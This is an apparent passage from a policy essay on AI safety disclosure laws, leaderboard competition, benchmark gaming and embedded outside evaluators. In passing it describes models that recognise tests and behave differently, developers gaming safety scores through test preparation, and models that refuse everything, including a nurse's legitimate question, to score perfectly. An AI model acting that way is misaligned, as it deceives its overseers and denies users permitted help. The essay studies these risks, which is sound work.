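The death rate among bypass patients fell, but Dranove and colleagues attribute this to surgeons operating on healthier people rather than to improved care. One benefit of the report cards was that more of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals, where they may have received better care. But the researchers concluded that the policy harmed patients overall, at least in the short run. Their data cover at most the first four years, which may be too short a period to see weak surgeons improve or stop operating.

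Peterson, DeLong and colleagues (1998) reached a more favorable conclusion in *The effects of New York's bypass surgery provider profiling*, which examined whether elderly New Yorkers had lost access to surgery. According to California Healthline's *Cardiac Care*, the share who left the state for a bypass fell from 12.5 to 11.3 percent, and heart attack patients became more likely to have the surgery. Dranove and colleagues also found more bypasses, so the researchers disagree mainly about which patients got them.

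Chen and Meinecke (2012), in *Do Healthcare Report Cards Cause Providers to Select Patients and Raise Quality*, studied Pennsylvania in the early 1990s, when surgeons already had a reason to improve their figures but patients couldn't yet see them. The policy lowered the death rate among bypass patients by only 0.05 percentage points. Better surgery and healthier patients would each have lowered it, so Chen and Meinecke infer that neither happened. This seriously challenges the claim that report cards lead surgeons to choose healthier patients, but Dranove and colleagues date Pennsylvania's effect from 1993, after most of the period that Chen and Meinecke studied.

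Doctors often said that they or their colleagues avoided risky patients. In a survey of New York cardiologists who performed angioplasty, more than 83 percent of the 120 who replied agreed that published death rates might keep high-risk patients from getting the procedure (American Medical News, 2005). *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) describes a more revealing survey question about two equally risky operations: a bypass, which counted towards surgeons' published results, and an emergency repair of the aorta, which didn't. Two-thirds of the New York surgeons who answered said they would be less likely to perform the bypass.

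Leivaditis and colleagues call this aversion to risk the most consistently documented side effect of public reporting. They also report modest improvements in some outcomes. Some places stopped counting heart attack patients in cardiogenic shock, whose hearts can't pump enough blood, and doctors there became less reluctant to treat high-risk patients. So the side effect seems to depend partly on which cases are counted.

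Surgeons responded to published ratings even though patients may have paid little attention to them. The Commonwealth Fund's *Patients May Be Making Fatal Mistake Ignoring Bypass Ratings* describes research on New York from 1989 to 2002 that found no real evidence that patients used the ratings to choose a hospital. *Information and Quality when Motivation is Intrinsic* (Kolstad 2013) found that surgeons in Pennsylvania responded four times as strongly to news about their own performance as to profit incentives. Engineers may similarly want their model to do well on a safety test even if few customers read the result, and this could lead them to make the model safer or to avoid the hard cases.

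An AI developer can avoid hard cases by making its model refuse them. If a safety test contains only dangerous requests, a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. Such a model might also refuse a nurse's question about overdoses, but this would not affect its score. Adding harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, and counting refusals of them as errors, would lower the model's score.

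### What happens on AI leaderboards

The best data on competition over AI scores come from leaderboards, which rank models publicly. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, model developers that divide their investment among several capabilities, such as coding and mathematics. A developer's payoff is

Σ wₖ × (chance of beating a rival in category k) − cost of investment

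where wₖ is the weight of each category and the chance is an average over all rivals. In the usual formula for these chances, a developer that is level with its rival in coding and improves by one unit raises its chance of winning from 50 to 73 percent. If it was already three units ahead, the same improvement raises its chance only from 95 to 98 percent. An improvement in a category with no weight is worth nothing.

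Developers competing on the same leaderboard can still build different models. In one of the paper's examples, each of two developers is four times as productive as the other at one capability, and each invests only in its own strength. In another, the developers have very different strengths but end up with nearly identical capability profiles, partly because one category carries 65 percent of the weight. The choice of weights can therefore affect what developers build as well as how they rank.

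Raman and colleagues then looked at ratings from LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Their data cover 422 models from 59 organizations between March 2024 and September 2026. They also used data from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many developers' models.

Developers improved most in the categories where they were behind. When a developer released a new leading model, each additional 10 points by which its previous leading model had trailed the best rival in a category was associated with 4.8 points more improvement in that category. The estimate is based on 106 releases by 12 developers, and the relationship was positive for 10 of the developers. Chance could produce some of this pattern, because a model with an unluckily low rating tends to have a better-rated successor. The estimated effect of chance is only about 1 point of improvement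 for every 10 points of gap, and the main estimate is corrected for it.

The field also became more crowded. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the top model's lead over the tenth-ranked model fell by 53 percent, and its lead over the fiftieth fell by 66 percent. The number of developers within 100 points of the top model more than doubled. Use of models on OpenRouter spread across more developers over a similar period.

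Developers still kept some distinct strengths and weaknesses. After the researchers adjusted for each developer's overall level, 29 of the 104 combinations of developer and category were consistently above or consistently below average in every quarter. Anthropic's models, for example, were always relatively weak in the English category. These differences grew at first and later shrank, so developers may yet become more alike.

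The study shows that developers tend to catch up on things a public leaderboard scores, as one would expect if scores attract effort. But as Raman and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that publishing the scores caused developers to change direction. It has no comparison group of developers whose scores stayed private. A developer with a weak coding model would hear about it from customers anyway, and could learn from rivals' research or hire their staff. The study also can't show whether developers neglected safety, because none of its eight categories measures it.

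### Choosing what to submit, and tests that wear out

A developer can also publish a higher score without building a better model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta privately tested 27 versions on the Arena before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions are equally good but their ratings vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 10 points, a developer that publishes only the highest rating will overstate its model's score by about 20 points on average.

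A gain of this size matters more now that the top models' scores are closer together. But SB 53 requires a report on the model a developer deploys, which makes it harder to publish results for one version and sell another. Developers can still withhold entire evaluations that the law doesn't require.

Benchmarks also become less useful as developers use them. SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real software problems, was once a standard measure of coding ability. In February 2026 OpenAI said it was no longer useful, according to Epoch AI, because some of its problems had appeared in models' training data and many of the tests OpenAI audited marked correct solutions as wrong. The faulty tests make it easier to detect that a model has seen the problems before. If a benchmark wrongly rejects every correct solution to a tenth of its problems, a perfect programmer scores 90 percent,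 and a model that scores 97 percent has probably seen some of the answers.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested an apparent remedy, keeping the questions secret, in a simulated market with six developers and 51 groups of customers. Developers never saw exactly how much each benchmark rewarded each capability, but they could learn from their scores and redirect their investment. Customers were satisfied only if a model was good at what they needed. On average, the benchmarks gave more weight to reasoning and coding than customers did, and later in the simulation the benchmarks gave too little weight to safety.

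Secret questions narrowed the gap between scores and satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few, because the secret questions sometimes rewarded a different mix of capabilities. So secrecy stops a developer from memorizing answers but doesn't fix a test that measures the wrong thing. Dave and colleagues present the simulation as a source of hypotheses, and its results depend partly on how they defined customers' needs.

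Some models can also recognize that they are being tested and behave differently (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025, *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*), so even a secret, well-designed test may not predict how they behave in ordinary use.

### Safer models or better test-takers?

No law in California, New York or the EU requires every developer to publish a score on the same safety test. Developers describe different tests in their own words, which limits competition over any single number but also makes it hard for customers to reward the safest model. A common score would be easier to compare, and it would be about the model, whereas a rating of a safety framework mostly rewards a well-written plan.

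The effect of such a score depends on how easily a developer can raise it by preparing for the test. Suppose the developer in the earlier example can also assign some of its 100 researchers to test preparation, such as training the model on requests that closely resemble the test questions. This raises the safety score but makes the model no safer in use. Let e be how effective preparation is at raising the score compared with real safety work. The weights on capability, safety and preparation are then 2, 2 and e, and the developer again divides its staff in proportion to the squares of these weights.

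| Published scores | Capability | Real safety work | Test preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Capability only | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Both, preparation useless (e = 0) | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Both, e = 1 | 44 | 44 | 11 |
| Both, e = 2 | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| Both, e = 4 | 17 | 17 | 67 |

Even a fairly poor safety test helps in this example. When preparation is twice as effective as real work, a third of the staff do nothing useful, but 33 people work on safety, compared with 20 when only capability has a score. The safety score starts to do harm once e passes about 3.5. At e = 4, only 17 people do real safety work, yet the score is about eight times what it would be with 20 people on safety and nobody preparing for the test. As with the surgeons, the published figure can improve a great deal while what it is meant to measure gets worse.

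These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured e for any AI safety test. It probably varies a lot from test to test. A developer can train a model fairly easily to refuse a known list of dangerous requests, but preparing for skilled testers who spend weeks inventing new ways around its safeguards is harder. If the test is broad enough, preparing for it can also improve safety, since a model that resists every attack the testers can think of is probably safer in use too.

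If developers are competing to make models safer, and not just to pass the test, their models should also do better on tests of the same danger that the developers haven't seen. Suppose the average published score rises from 70 to 90, while the average on an unseen test of equal difficulty rises from 70 to 72. Only a tenth of the improvement has carried over, which suggests that developers are competing to pass the test. If the average on the unseen test rises to 88 instead, most of the improvement is real.

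Dangers that the test leaves out are also worth tracking. If models improve on the published measure but become easier to misuse in other ways, developers have probably shifted effort from one kind of safety to another. A lower rate of harmful answers also means little if the model refuses many more legitimate requests, just as a lower death rate after surgery meant little without data on what happened to the patients surgeons turned away.

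Harm in actual use would be the most direct evidence, but it is a much less practical measure for AI catastrophes than for surgery. About one in ten elderly bypass patients in Dranove and colleagues' data died within a year, so researchers could detect a change of one percentage point. A catastrophe of the kind SB 53 defines may never happen, and a year without one would be almost no evidence of whether a high safety score was deserved. Researchers therefore have to rely mostly on fresh tests, which stay fresh only until developers have had time to prepare for them.

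## Who should see what, and how the effects could be measured

A test stays useful longer if developers can't see its questions, but then everyone else has to trust whoever wrote them. Lawmakers face similar trade-offs with everything a developer discloses. They can ask for information to be disclosed publicly or in confidence, immediately or after a delay, as exact results or broad ranges, and with or without an outside check.

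| Choice | What outsiders learn | What rivals learn | Response it weakens | Response it strengthens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential, not public | Little, unless the regulator acts | Little, unless the information leaks | Pursuit after a warning, and refusing one party a safeguard in case others demand it | Quiet neglect of safety, and racing because nobody can tell whether rivals have slowed |
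| Delayed, not immediate | The same facts, later | Where the discloser stood some months ago | Pursuit | Secret racing, which goes unnoticed for longer |
| Banded, not exact | A rough level | A rough position | Chasing small gains in test scores | Effort to land on the right side of a boundary |
| Checked, not self-reported | More reliable facts | More reliable facts, and perhaps leaked secrets | Selective reporting and half-hearted tests | Limits on what evaluators may see |

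### How each choice works

Confidential reporting works best when only a few people can act on the information. In Ding's example, adding a confidential channel cut the share of public warnings that led to pursuit from 61 to 8 percent. A public mandate can discourage testing because a bad result reduces sales. Confidential reporting removes that deterrent, but it also removes the commercial reason to test, because a good result can't increase sales if only a regulator sees it. A confidential mandate therefore has to require the tests as well as the reports.

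Confidentiality also leaves the regulator as the main check on the developer. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking its own framework because the framework was public. And if reports are confidential, a company that would slow down if its rivals did can't use them to check whether they have.

Delaying public disclosure of a dangerous capability gives defenders time to prepare. Suppose a developer finds in January that its model can break into hospital computers, tells the software's maintainers at once and tells the public in April. The maintainers have three months to repair the flaws, and rivals that expect to reach the same capability by May have little reason to rush. But if the developer had promised to slow down and secretly broke that promise in January, the same delay would give it a three-month lead before anyone could respond. A rule that delays news of dangerous capabilities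 therefore shouldn't automatically delay news about the pace of development.

Bands hide small differences, so they reduce the reward for gaining one more point on a test, except near a boundary. If a score of 80 earns a "low risk" label, a developer at 79 will work hard for one more point, while a developer at 65 may not. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report had a similar problem. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and it thought the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

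Bands might not calm a close race either. If two developers are both in the top band, each learns that the other is near, but not which of them is ahead. The race models discussed earlier don't cover this case.

An outside check helps most against selective or careless reporting. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in Anthropic's February risk report that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one, and METR judged the evidence as a whole inadequate. METR still agreed with the conclusion, mainly because of other evidence that appeared after the model's release. Anthropic's conclusion was therefore probably right, but its report didn't give readers enough evidence to know that.

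### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. He called this "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments" and compared it to bank supervision, in which officials sometimes work alongside a bank's staff (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI.

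Both companies said publicly that evaluators should have editorial independence, but privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). They feared that evaluators could carry secrets to rivals. The precautions under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at more than one company at a time.

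Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had begun giving METR this access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR employees work at Anthropic with company equipment, according to EconoTimes (*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

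A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with those in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
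|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Continuing | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and many past transcripts |
| Publication | Its own risk assessments | Two reports | One report, on released models only |
| Redaction | Anthropic may remove non-public information | OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable | OpenAI may ask to remove intellectual property and other non-public information |

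OpenAI's other two assessors have different tasks. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's plan for METR to look for misbehavior in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work.

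Altman had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Transluce agrees that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI publicly matched Anthropic's promise but offered weaker terms in practice. Public comparison between companies may explain why OpenAI followed Anthropic at all, but OpenAI had also pledged to use outside evaluators under a White House accord.

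METR's first results from inside Anthropic show how much redaction can remove. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers", which is the proprietary cost discussed earlier. METR could still publish an unwelcome judgment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

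Redaction mattered less in an earlier exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. That exercise examined whether AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes, while the October assessment examined how much AI was speeding up research. Two cases are weak evidence, but companies seem to guard information about their research speed especially closely, and rivals would need that information to verify restraint.

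All three evaluators in the table may disclose whether redactions affected their conclusions. Apollo Research calls this kind of right "meta-transparency." This right discourages withholding, because readers know that something is missing. Transluce's terms have a more serious gap, because it can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally but can't publish results about it. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's full findings.

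Not everyone considers these evaluators independent. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff and close ties to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any power METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, although it says pooled or government funding would be better. Transluce, by contrast, accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot. Anthropic concedes in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

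Companies can also turn evaluators down. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute for testing.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) raises a broader objection. Researchers have no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, and AI companies don't yet make standardized claims about it that an outsider could clearly verify. If evaluators publish conclusions without the evidence, other researchers will find it harder to develop such methods. Ding's model leaves out this drawback of confidentiality.

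### Telling defenders without telling rivals

In 2024, as Ding notes, O'Brien and colleagues proposed institutions for coordinated confidential disclosure by frontier developers. Coordinated disclosure is already common in software security, where someone who finds a flaw usually tells the maintainer before telling the public.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) sets out a related scheme in which different recipients get different information. Only governments would learn about training runs, model designs and planned uses. Governments, other developers and independent experts would receive risk assessments, reports of accidents and near misses, evidence of dangerous capabilities, and details of safeguards. A developer would receive this information only if it contributed its own.

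This reciprocity gives developers a reason to take part, but it would also let participating rivals see evidence of dangerous capabilities, which Ding's confidential channel is meant to prevent. A developer with an important lead might then stay out of the scheme or report as little as possible. Kolt and colleagues also acknowledge that the categories overlap, since a new alignment method can be both a safeguard and an advance in capability.

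Governments have adopted parts of this idea. A 2023 American executive order required developers to report safety test results to the federal government for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but Dave and colleagues note that required reporting ended in 2025. Regulators in California and the EU now receive some confidential reports but don't pass them on. A developer that finds a dangerous capability doesn't have to tell the software maintainers or vaccine makers who could protect people from it. Anthropic did tell maintainers about Mythos, but voluntarily and with a public announcement.

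A better arrangement, though nobody has tested it, might send evidence of a danger quickly and confidentially to the people who can defend against it. Rivals would learn about safeguards they could copy, and an evaluator would check whether each company was keeping to its promised pace. The public would see the exact wording of safety promises, the evaluators' conclusions and a description of anything withheld. METR might be able to check the pace of both Anthropic and OpenAI, since it has agreements with both, but the companies would have to trust it with the information they guard most closely.

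### What to measure

Researchers could study the existing laws by tracking four outcomes.

| Outcome | Measure | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Release timing | Days between the end of training and public release | Product problems also delay releases |
| Number of tests run | Tests started, and hours spent on each | Developers may publish more tests without running more |
| Precision of promises | Share of promises that name a trigger, an action and a deadline | A longer document may contain more promises of every kind |
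| Rivals' training schedules | Start dates planned before a disclosure, compared with actual ones | Training runs also move because of chip supplies or technical trouble |

People rating the promises shouldn't know which company wrote each one or when. Giving defenders wider access, as OpenAI did after the Mythos warning, shouldn't count as pursuit.

### What to compare

The pay studies compared places before and after a law took effect. The corresponding dates for AI are August 2025 for the EU's duties, January 2026 for California's and January 2027 for New York's. If New York's requirement to describe practices "in detail" makes a difference, frameworks should become more precise around January 2027. Researchers can still record how developers behave before then.

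Researchers could also compare companies above California's revenue threshold with those below it, or models that only the EU's computing threshold covers with larger ones that the American thresholds also cover.

If the EU's heavier duties delay releases, the gap between a model's American and European release dates should grow for models above the EU's computing threshold but not for smaller models from the same company. European privacy law could delay both groups, so comparing the groups would remove much of its effect.

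### Why the effects will be hard to detect

Only a handful of companies develop frontier models. Suppose a law covers three of six similar companies, and these three cut their testing more than any of the others. There are 20 ways to choose three companies from six, so chance alone would produce this result one time in 20. Also, real laws cover the largest developers, which differ from the rest in many other ways.

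Counting releases instead of companies helps only a little. Suppose the time from training to release has a standard deviation of 30 days, and researchers have 20 releases from before a law and 20 from after it. They could reliably detect a change of about 27 days but would usually miss a two-week delay. If releases from the same company tend to resemble each other, the smallest reliably detectable change would be even larger.

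Developers also sell much the same products worldwide and can write one framework to satisfy several laws. A California law may therefore change what a company does in Texas, which makes Texas a poor comparison. Companies exempt from the law can react too. If a disclosure leads an exempt rival to speed up, a researcher who uses that rival as the comparison will mistake part of the law's effect for what would have happened without it.

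Another problem is that developers knew these laws were coming and could change their behavior early. Researchers could look at provisions that lawmakers added or removed late, such as the requirement for public risk assessments of internally used models, which California dropped. If developers had been preparing these assessments and stopped after the amendment, that would be good evidence that the requirement had affected their behavior.

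The largest developers were already publishing frameworks and system cards, so the laws may have changed little for them. Researchers could rank developers by how much they disclosed before the laws, much as Mas did with California's cities. Any direct effect of the laws should be largest at the companies that had disclosed least.

### What confidential logs would add

Public documents can't show how much testing developers do. Suppose a developer runs 60 tests and publishes 30, then runs 50 and publishes 45 after a law takes effect. Outsiders would see 50% more tests, although the developer had cut its testing by a sixth.

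Ding therefore recommends requiring confidential evaluation logs, held by an oversight body or an outside evaluator, alongside voluntary public warnings. To be useful, a log would need an entry when each test starts, so that abandoned tests are recorded too. It would list the model version, the hours and computing power used, the result, and whether the developer published it. The developer could also publish a cryptographic hash of the log each month, as Anthropic did for software flaws, to make later changes detectable.

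Logs would show which findings developers withhold and whether the most advanced developers withhold more. They could also help test the prediction from Ding's model that rivals respond more strongly to a warning required by law than to the same warning issued voluntarily. But if a regulator can use logs to block a release, developers may run fewer probing tests or do informal experiments that they don't call tests. And logs that start when a law takes effect wouldn't cover earlier behavior, so researchers would also need access to companies' old testing records.

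### Results that would count for and against each mechanism

| Mechanism | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Promises shrink | A developer's legally enforceable promises become vaguer while its voluntary ones don't | Enforceable promises become as precise as voluntary ones, or more so |
| Developers test less | Logs show covered developers spending fewer hours looking for unfamiliar dangers | Those hours hold steady or rise compared with exempt developers |
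| Warnings cause pursuit | Rivals start training runs earlier than they had planned before a warning | Training plans stay the same and only access for defenders expands |
| Close rivals cut safety | Companies shorten safety testing after learning that a rival is closer than they thought | Testing time doesn't change with the size of the gap |
| Visible restraint spreads | Rivals slow down soon after an evaluator confirms that one company has | Rivals keep to their planned speed or go faster |
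| Scores become targets | Published safety scores rise while scores on fresh tests barely move | Both sets of scores rise together |

No single result would be conclusive, because each could have another cause. A regulator could get stronger evidence by randomly choosing which reports to publish immediately and which to publish after 90 days. Developers couldn't influence which reports came out first, and if six developers each filed five, researchers could compare 30 reports instead of six companies. The regulator would need legal authority to do this, and it would have to exclude from the experiment any report of a danger that the public needed to know about immediately.
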